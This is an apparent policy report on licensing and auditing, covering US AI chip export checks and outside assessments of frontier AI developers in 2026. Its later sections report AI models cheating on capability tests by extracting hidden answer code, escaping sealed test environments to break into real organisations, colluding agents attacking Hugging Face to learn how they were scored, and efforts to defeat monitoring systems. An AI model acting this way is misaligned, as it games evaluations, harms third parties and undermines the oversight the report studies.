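BIS can also examine a customer once and then let it receive many shipments. Under the Validated End-User programme, which BIS created in 2007, a committee from several government departments approves a company's facilities in China or India. Suppliers can then send agreed items there without a licence for each shipment.

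In October 2024 BIS extended the programme to data centres in other countries, so that they could buy advanced AI chips more easily. The extension excluded a group of countries that includes China. Under the rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), an applicant had to supply:

- a list of its current and potential customers, unless the law or other exceptional circumstances prevented this
- its links to companies on American restricted lists
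- its physical security, cybersecurity and staff-access arrangements
- an account of how much computing power its various uses needed
- its plan for keeping prohibited technology and suppliers out.

The applicant's government also had to give the United States assurances about safe and secure use of the technology. The applicant had to agree to visits by American officials and, once approved, report twice a year on its stock of chips, how it used them and who its customers were. BIS could suspend or revoke the approval.

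This gives the authority much more information about use than an occasional visit would. But most of that information comes from the data centre. BIS mentioned third-party monitoring only as one example of a security measure. A US official would have to compare the reports with the data centre's records to find out whether it had left a customer off the list.

BIS created two more kinds of validated status in January 2025 under its AI Diffusion rule. The Trump administration planned to rescind that rule formally by the end of fiscal year 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026).

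The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also withdrawn approval. Its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese operations from the validated end-user programme, along with a former Intel plant in Dalian that SK hynix had bought. Suppliers to these sites would need licences from 31 December 2025, and BIS expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year.

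In the rule, BIS does not accuse the companies of misuse or give a reason for its decision. It had called the programme a "loophole", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is 'Loophole,' Plans to Delist Samsung, SK Hynix* (2025), but two years earlier it had updated the same companies' authorisations. Removing the authorisations made it harder to bring in new equipment, but the plants kept the machines they already had. The companies could also keep buying under the old terms for four months.

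### Testing AI chips before they leave

Since 15 January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has considered exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar AI chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires, among other conditions, that an independent laboratory in the United States review every shipment before export.

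The laboratory checks the chip against the exporter's license application to BIS. It certifies that four measurements are no higher than the exporter stated: the chip's total processing performance, the amount of memory in its package, and the speeds at which it exchanges data with its memory and with other chips.

The laboratory may choose a representative sample instead of testing every chip, and BIS did not set a sample size. If 1% of a large shipment were more powerful than declared, a random sample of 100 chips would have about a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance.

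The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or the sale, apart from its fee. BIS can disqualify it at any time and for any reason. The exporter still selects the laboratory, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. However, a second laboratory could easily recheck chips from the same batch.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said when announcing the rule that testing would verify the product's "performance and security", but the rule requires the laboratory to certify only technical capabilities and functions. The laboratory does not have to establish who will use the chips, whether the buyer will resell them, or what models the buyer will train on them.

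BIS relies mainly on information from the buyer and the exporter about how the chips are used after delivery. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for a military or other prohibited use, describes the data centre's physical security, and passes on the buyer's account of how it screens its customers. The exporter must also list any intended remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out computing power, it must agree not to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed on the licence, or without BIS's authorisation.

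A written account of customer screening shows that a procedure exists, but not that anybody follows it or that it works. BIS promises to routinely confirm the relevant details by any method it considers appropriate. According to the inspector general, BIS mainly uses end-use checks to verify that buyers have not diverted exports, and in fiscal year 2024 there were 174 post-shipment verifications for all American exports to China and Hong Kong.

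### What the authority can still stop

If BIS discovers that it should not have licensed an export, what it can do depends on what the customer received:

| What the customer received | What the authority can still stop | What it cannot easily undo |
|---|---|---|
| A chip or machine | Further orders, parts and technical help | Possession of the item |
| Regular supplies, such as reactor fuel | The next delivery | Possession of earlier deliveries |
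| Access to an AI model on the developer's computers | All further use through that account | What the user has already done or learned |
| A copy of the model's weights | Access to later versions | Possession and further copying |

Penalties may deter other exporters, but they do not change the last column, because the goods remain abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed about $324 million in penalties in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*.

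Stopping future supply works best when the customer needs more of the product. But it can backfire, as Americans feared it would at Tarapur.

The possibility of a remedy affects how good the original audit has to be. In the earlier licensing example, a violation would do 99 times as much harm as a compliant use would do good, so the authority could accept at most a 1% chance of one. If it can prevent a share *r* of the harm after granting permission, the threshold rises from *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*) to

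*B* ÷ [*B* + (1 − *r*)*H*].

If the authority can prevent 90% of the harm by cutting off a hosted service, the threshold becomes about 9.2%, and it can accept a customer with a 5% chance of a violation without any audit. But a quick cut-off helps only if somebody notices the misuse. If the authority notices half of all violations and prevents 90% of the harm in those cases, *r* is 45% and the threshold is only about 1.8%. It would then again need a clean report from inspectors who catch most violators before accepting that customer.

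For copied weights, *r* may be close to zero. As with a shipped chip, the customer can keep using them after the authority withdraws permission, but weights are even harder to control. An officer can count chips to see whether any are missing, but if a customer secretly copies a set of weights, the original stays where it was, so an end-use check could find nothing wrong. The authority also could not confirm that the customer had deleted every copy. The weights also keep working without spare parts or further deliveries.

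Running a large model takes a lot of computing power, so an authority could still restrict the supply of chips to a customer with a stolen or misused copy. That would do little to stop a customer that already had enough chips, or one that passed the weights to someone who did.

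## Which decisions about frontier AI now turn on outside assessments

In 2026 the American government twice affected when the public could use a new AI model, acting both times as examiner and authority. Private audits have a smaller role. Several laws, bills and promises now call for them, but none makes release depend on a favourable result.

### Two releases in the summer of 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities that could also help hackers. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order. It set up a voluntary process for the government to examine frontier models before public release, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Under the order, nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing,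 preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model. Export controls normally limit what foreigners can receive, but these forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from public access. The government has since lifted the controls.

The order and the controls are legally consistent because the disclaimer covers only the powers that the section creates, and the Commerce Department already had authority over exports. But a developer who read the order on 2 June would hardly have expected the government to force a model off the market by 12 June.

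OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 two weeks after that. It showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and announced on 26 June that "at their request, we are starting with a limited preview". Only a small group of trusted partners could use the models, and OpenAI told the government who they were. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called this "bad news", because OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch.

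In these decisions the government took the places of both the IAEA and the NRC.

In early August the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier developers, the last step the June order required, and declined to publish it. So outsiders cannot check which tests a model has to pass, who runs them, or what the government will do if a developer refuses to take part.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

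In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner concedes that no single step by the administration creates a licensing regime. But he argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He thinks the controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, and that OpenAI took note. The Center for American Progress, the think tank that published the piece, often criticizes the administration.

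The administration says the process is voluntary, and the order's disclaimer supports this. Trump has since described his approach to AI companies as "self-policing". OpenAI also referred to a request, which a company can in principle decline.

The word "licensing" fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's, because Anthropic could not keep its models on the market without breaking the law, while OpenAI agreed to wait. Given the timing, it is plausible that OpenAI agreed because of what had happened to Anthropic, but its public statements neither confirm this nor rule it out.

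Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects mainly to the secrecy. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk", so the company had some reason to suspect the government's motives. Conner also imagines the White House giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election. He has no evidence that this happened, but it would be hard to detect without public rules.

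Gilinsky made a similar complaint in 1978 about the State Department's recommendations to the NRC. GPT-5.6 might have been cleared because it did well in tests, because OpenAI had added safeguards, or because the White House wanted an American product on sale. The NRC must publish its reasons when it cannot approve an export, but the public has nothing comparable for either AI decision.

### Audit rules and their legal effect

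The rules on outside assessment differ in who carries it out and in what a bad result can lead to:

| Arrangement | Outside assessment | Effect on the release of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit from 2028 | None directly, since the audit follows the calendar |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Recognition and registration of auditors | None directly, since the laws concern who may audit |
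| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Annual compliance audit, and a deeper review of the largest developers | None automatically, but an auditor's warning can lead to an emergency order |
| White House Accord | An external auditor that each company hires | Left to the company |
| EU AI Act | Evaluation by the European Commission or experts it appoints | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model but does not approve it beforehand |

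American states acted before Congress. According to Crowell & Moring, their laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, and Illinois also requires safety audits. A yearly audit cannot serve as a licence for each model, because a model released a month after one audit could be in public use for 11 months before the next.

California's new laws create a process for validating auditors. SB 813 provides for independent verification organizations (IVOs), bodies the government recognises as fit to assess AI developers. AB 1405 covers the registration and independence of AI auditors. An official list should help a developer or a court exclude obvious amateurs. But certification did little to improve Gujarat's pollution audits, which nobody regularly rechecked.

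### Two audits in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and would require two different audits.

The first applies to large developers, meaning those with revenues above $50 million that spend at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Each would publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire a third party every year to check whether it had substantially complied. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result.

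This audit would mainly establish that people followed a procedure. The developer writes the framework, subject to minimum requirements from the Commerce Department, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework.

The second audit is for very large developers, those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period. They would also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are good enough. It would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. If it learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have a week to report that.

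The bill defines "good enough" as mitigation that makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is close to the earlier rule for granting export licences, but the NRC made that sort of judgement itself and never asked the IAEA to.

Under the bill, private firms called independent verification organizations (IVOs) would have to judge whether a model's benefits justify its risks. A specialist can test whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, but has no special knowledge of how much economic growth or medical research would justify a small chance of an attack. Two IVOs could agree on every test result and still disagree about a model because they weigh its benefits differently. The government would therefore rely on a private firm's values as well as its measurements.

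### After a bad report

If an IVO finds a company's safeguards inadequate and recommends corrections, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to say whether the company's response is adequate, and the company must report to the Commerce Department within 30 days of receiving the original assessment. The bill leaves it to later regulations to specify when corrections become mandatory.

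The bill does not require the company to hold back a model in the meantime. Before developing or operating a frontier model, a large developer must file a statement naming its owners, offices and contacts, and pay a fee. When it releases a model, it must publish a report on the model's risks that covers how far a third party took part in the assessment. Neither document has to contain a favourable opinion. The company could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing the IVO access or failing to answer its recommendations, but those penalties concern the audit process rather than the release.

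Separately, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or use inside the company after finding that the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that reached the same conclusion would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The definitions make an "imminent" catastrophic risk easier to establish than the word suggests. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It is imminent if it is "present or impending". Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster may be years away. A Secretary could then act against many models, though a court might prefer a narrower reading.

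A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding on current facts. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and a federal court could review a final order. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

This would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, the Commerce Department might have needed a written finding before acting against Mythos, though it could still have argued that it had another reason to act, such as keeping the model from foreign adversaries. It is less clear how the bill would apply to a request like the one to OpenAI. The clause covers any action whose purpose is to limit a release,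 but it helps only a developer willing to sue.

### How the bill would supervise auditors

The developer would still choose its IVO. To offset this, the Commerce Department would have to determine that an IVO is independent of the AI industry before licensing it. The department could also order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. These reassessments resemble the back-checks in Gujarat, but the bill sets no minimum number, so an IVO would not know whether the department planned to recheck anything.

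The rules on losing a licence create a stronger incentive. If models that an IVO verified have inadequate safeguards, the department must revoke its licence unless the IVO can show that it identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO therefore has reason to report its doubts, even if a client dislikes them. It might also report so many minor weaknesses that officials stop reading its reports closely.

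The bill would almost remove the threat of lawsuits against licensed IVOs. An IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, unless clear and convincing evidence showed that its wilful misconduct had killed or seriously injured someone. TÜV had no such protection over the PIP implants. The immunity would make the quality of audits depend heavily on whether the Commerce Department is willing to withdraw licences, though supporters can argue that few firms would assess frontier models if one mistake could bankrupt them.

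### Support for the bill and its prospects

Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in September, the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

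A national law could also spare companies from having to follow different laws in each state. The introduced text would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk disclosure, incident reporting and third-party auditing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports the view of Trahan's office that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Illinois could presumably no longer enforce its own audits. California's rules for auditors might partly survive, because the bar covers only the duties of developers, not those of the auditors they hire.

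Trahan no longer supports that arrangement. On 19 November she released an outline that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

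Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If Congress does not pass the bill before the newly elected members take their seats in January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers, which improves the chances of Trahan's version. But at a panel on 1 December, neither a Republican state legislator from Utah nor a privacy advocate expected a comprehensive federal law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

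### The White House Accord

In the meantime, the companies have made promises to the president. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Each company promised to have:

1. internal controls that monitor models during training and use, for example for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons
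2. an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems
3. an independent external auditor that assesses whether the controls work properly
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the others and receives their reports.

The auditor would therefore report to the board of the company that hired it. The Accord gives no agency the power to refuse a release if the report is bad. It says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time".

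The White House met the companies again on 3 December and announced a timetable, according to CNA (2026). The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same day to review compliance.

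On this timetable, a company may have an auditor for a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply. That is not a serious problem if the auditor spends January learning how the company works. It would be more worrying if the auditor helped write the standards, because it would later have to judge its own advice. A board committee that first meets on 31 January could also have very little evidence of compliance to review.

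The Accord could still have some effect. A director who receives a written warning from an outside auditor will find it harder to claim ignorance after an accident, and investors or courts may ask what the board did about the warning. This works only if the auditor is free to write the warning, and it may not be, because the company that hired it can replace it.

### The European Commission's powers

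The EU has given more of this work to a public authority. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission. Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, but the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model, which may prompt an evaluation. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

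An outside assessment can lead to a model's removal in Europe, but the European Commission chooses the assessor and decides what to do with the result. The assessor therefore doesn't depend on the developer as a client. However, the evaluation may come after release, when a recall would do little about weights that people have already copied.

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified external evaluators test their riskiest models before release. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early enough and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while few people can do the work, but it means the code does not strictly require an outside evaluation before release.

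### Who should do the assessing

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, favours an industry standards body. Supporters can argue that the companies' own engineers understand the models best and can update a test much faster than a legislature can. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, made a related suggestion at the December panel. He wanted lawmakers to define what an audit would measure and to draw on established organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization, for objective ways to document compliance.

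If a government accepted such a body's conclusions without checking them, its position would be close to Kennedy's in 1978. The IAEA's members also fund and oversee their own inspectorate, so an inspectorate can be useful even when those it inspects are self-interested. But the IAEA answers to well over a hundred governments with different interests, some deeply suspicious of each other, while a handful of AI companies could share an interest in easy tests. The Accord's signatories will meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warn may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development.

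Government testing is closer to what Gilinsky wanted, because the authority forms its own view of the danger. Officials can use classified information about weapons and enemy hackers that a private auditor would never see, and they don't depend on the developer for business. Alan Butler, the privacy advocate on the December panel, questioned whether federal agencies had the necessary expertise and coordination. The Center for American Progress worries more about what a president might do with the power. It wants Congress to require disclosure and to allow court appeals and even a congressional override.

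The second objection can hold without the first, since a government laboratory could become very good at testing models while the White House used its results selectively. Publishing the criteria would help, as would separating the people who test from those who decide, which Gilinsky proposed for nuclear exports. The framework finished in August did neither, as far as the public could see.

The third approach is private audits under public supervision, as in the FRONTIER Act. It resembles the NRC majority's position in 1982, since the government would rely heavily on the auditors while keeping its own sources of information and the power to intervene. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told a conference in September that third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. According to Doug Fiefia, the Republican on the December panel,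 Utah's legislators believe the public wants mandatory audits and are looking for a way to provide them without expanding government. They are also debating how to prevent conflicts of interest when a company selects and pays its own auditor.

Fiefia's two aims partly conflict. When clients choose their own auditors, someone else probably needs to recheck the auditors' work, and for frontier AI that means public employees who can repeat difficult tests. A state or federal agency with too few such employees would have to take most audit conclusions on trust.

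The number of auditors also matters. The FRONTIER Act would require the GAO to report every year on how many licensed IVOs there are and whether they can meet demand. If only two or three could assess a very large developer, the Commerce Department would hesitate to revoke an IVO's licence even after a bad failure, because the developer might then have nobody to assess it.

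## What an audit of a frontier AI developer can establish

A licensing authority might want an auditor to confirm five claims about a frontier AI developer. They are listed here roughly from the easiest to the hardest to establish:

1. The developer followed its own written safety policy.
2. Its model weights are secure against theft.
3. The model's dangerous capabilities are below a set threshold.
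4. The safeguards against misuse hold.
5. The model will stay within its authorised scope, so it will not do things that nobody gave it permission to do.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how confident an auditor is in its findings. A higher level does not mean the company is safer, because an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are terrible.

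| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor still cannot rule out | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several versions of the model, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, or gaps between documents and practice | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, decision records and staff interviews | Secret training runs, long-running concealment, or problems outside the sample | Early to mid-2026 |
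| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, including weights, training data and internal messages about safety | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself, or tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes and negligence, but probably not fraud. At limited assurance, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At moderate assurance, it relies mainly on evidence it gathered itself, but still assumes the company is not deceiving it. A high-assurance conclusion is very likely to be true, though Brundage and colleagues think a determined sceptic would not rely on it when the stakes are very high. Their standard for very high assurance comes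 from arms control, and they suggest the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

They recommend limited assurance as the minimum for all frontier AI, and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as those that released a model within three months of the state of the art in the past year. When they wrote, they considered high assurance very difficult at best and very high assurance infeasible. The 2027 dates depended on large investments beginning soon.

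A limited audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, a moderate one $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, though these estimates are very uncertain. Even the highest figure is small for a company that spends billions on AI development, so audits are probably limited more by access and skilled people than by money.

### Did the developer follow its policy?

An auditor would compare the written policy with release checklists, records of decisions and reports of past incidents, and then ask staff what they actually did. This requires at least moderate assurance, because an auditor with limited access would mostly see what the company had written down.

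The auditor may see only a sample of the records. Suppose a developer made 40 release decisions in a year and skipped a required test in four of them. An auditor who examines ten decisions at random has about a 30% chance of missing all four. With good records, the auditor could examine all 40, which is why the claim that a developer ran its required tests is the easiest to check.

Developers also run research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the public product followed the policy and still miss a riskier system used only by staff. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, looked beyond public products in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public information about the risks from their internal use of AI.

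A finding about a past release stays true but does not cover the next one. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, with extra reviews after releases and serious incidents.

### Are the weights secure?

To assess a company's security, an auditor needs to know where it keeps its model weights, who can reach them, and how it protects its training systems and internal code. Testing the public product is not enough, because a company may protect that well and leave the stored weights exposed. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

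The auditor could also hire skilled hackers to try to steal the model weights. If they succeed, the weights are not secure. If they fail, the company has learned that it can resist people of their ability, but a foreign intelligence service may be more skilled and have more time.

Thieves can also gain access through auditors. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices.

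Security arrangements usually change slowly, but one careless change to someone's permissions can invalidate a good report the next day.

### Are dangerous capabilities below the threshold?

An auditor measures a model's capabilities by giving it difficult tasks. The auditor needs a version without the usual safety restrictions, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it.

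METR had such access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, before release. OpenAI also let METR see the model's unedited reasoning and answered some of METR's questions in writing (METR, 2026). An audit with this access provides roughly limited assurance.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating:

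| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust. The top of the middle range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. If a licence had required a time horizon below 50 hours, the model would have passed under the first method and failed under the other two. More careful measurement would not settle which method is right. Cheating counts as failure if the authority wants to know whether the model does honest work, but extracting hidden code may be the kind of skill the authority is worried about.

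METR still concluded that the model did not reach the Critical threshold that OpenAI's safety policy sets for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, so its conclusion depended partly on the audited company's own figures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also places the model below the lower High threshold, but METR did not say in its summary whether it agreed.

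A developer's own evidence can be even weaker. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because its models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the sample was small and earlier METR research had shown that people give poorly calibrated answers to surveys of this kind.

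A clean result may also mean that the testers weren't skilled enough to bring out the capability. The finding no longer applies once the developer trains a new version, or sooner if somebody connects the same model to better tools.

### Do the safeguards hold?

Safeguards against misuse include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and monitoring for abuse. The auditor has to attack them with the settings the public will face, and then switch some off to see how much each contributes.

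Unlike a nuclear inspector, the auditor can repeat the test thousands of times. If 300 independent attacks all fail, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attacks would succeed. But at a 1% success rate, a malicious user who tried 10,000 times would succeed about 100 times. If 3,000 attacks all failed, the auditor could lower the limit to 0.1%, or about ten successes in 10,000 tries. Both limits assume that real attackers use the same methods as the testers, and someone who finds a new method might succeed almost every time.

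Components that are safe on their own can also combine into an unsafe system. A model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation but help with parts of it in other conversations, or when connected to software that lets it carry out many steps by itself.

This finding goes out of date fastest, because the developer can loosen a filter, add a tool or change which model answers certain users without releasing anything that looks like a new version. Brundage and colleagues therefore want continuous automated checks. They also want auditors to confirm statistically, for moderate assurance, that the model in public use is the one they tested. Even then, the finding would not cover a stolen copy, which a thief can run without the filters.

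### Will the model stay within its authorised scope?

This is the hardest claim because it concerns what a model will do in situations that may not have come up yet. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests for models working against their developers, divides much of the problem into four smaller claims in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026):

1. Training did not reward the model for undermining the developer's control.
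2. Strong tests find no tendency to do so.
3. The model never tried it while the company was using it internally.
4. If the model reasoned about doing it, somebody would notice.

To check these, the auditor needs the training data, earlier versions of the model, and records of what it did and how it reasoned during ordinary work. Good test results are not enough, because models may behave differently when tested. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) adds that testing only the final version could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development.

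The fourth claim is the easiest to test directly. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its employees had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent one employee to do the same at OpenAI for three weeks, with results published in October. Both exercises found new weaknesses.

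A favourable finding on scope may not survive further training, or a decision to give the model wider permissions.

Tests can harm outsiders. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The test environments should have been sealed off, but the models reached the open internet, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR is investigating those incidents. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during another cybersecurity test. An authority that requires tests of dangerous abilities should therefore ask how the tester will contain the model.

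### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research to investigate the Hugging Face attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

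The investigators had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. They received:

- about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning
- the messages from the agents' main message board
- conversations in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers
- free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material, worth about $400,000.

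At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The larger set came from a broader search. To check whether it was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agents that had sent them. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

The auditors could not run the research model responsible for most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis. They found errors in the agents' work and expected that there were others.

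OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models had taken part in the attack, what they did and why. They excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. A licensing authority would most want answers to these excluded questions, because they concern what the models might do next. According to The Decoder, METR had recommended that a thorough investigation let outsiders run the models involved and search the training data.

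OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the arrangement. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. Gilinsky had suspected the IAEA's senior officials of similar caution, but Wijk and colleagues disclosed theirs and stood by their findings.

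### The first embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training and may hear about undocumented problems.

Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators, in an open letter, opposed embedding firms that do other significant business with the developer. Under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, direct payment would rule out high assurance, however much access Accenture had.

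Anthropic gave employee-level access to a six-person METR team in October. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, who works for a cybersecurity company, as objecting that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

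OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describe:

| Assessor | Work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons |
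| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and how well its monitors work | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly intended for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's team of six will stay for four months, which could be enough for moderate assurance if the team gets the evidence it asks for. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, which is only long enough for limited assurance.

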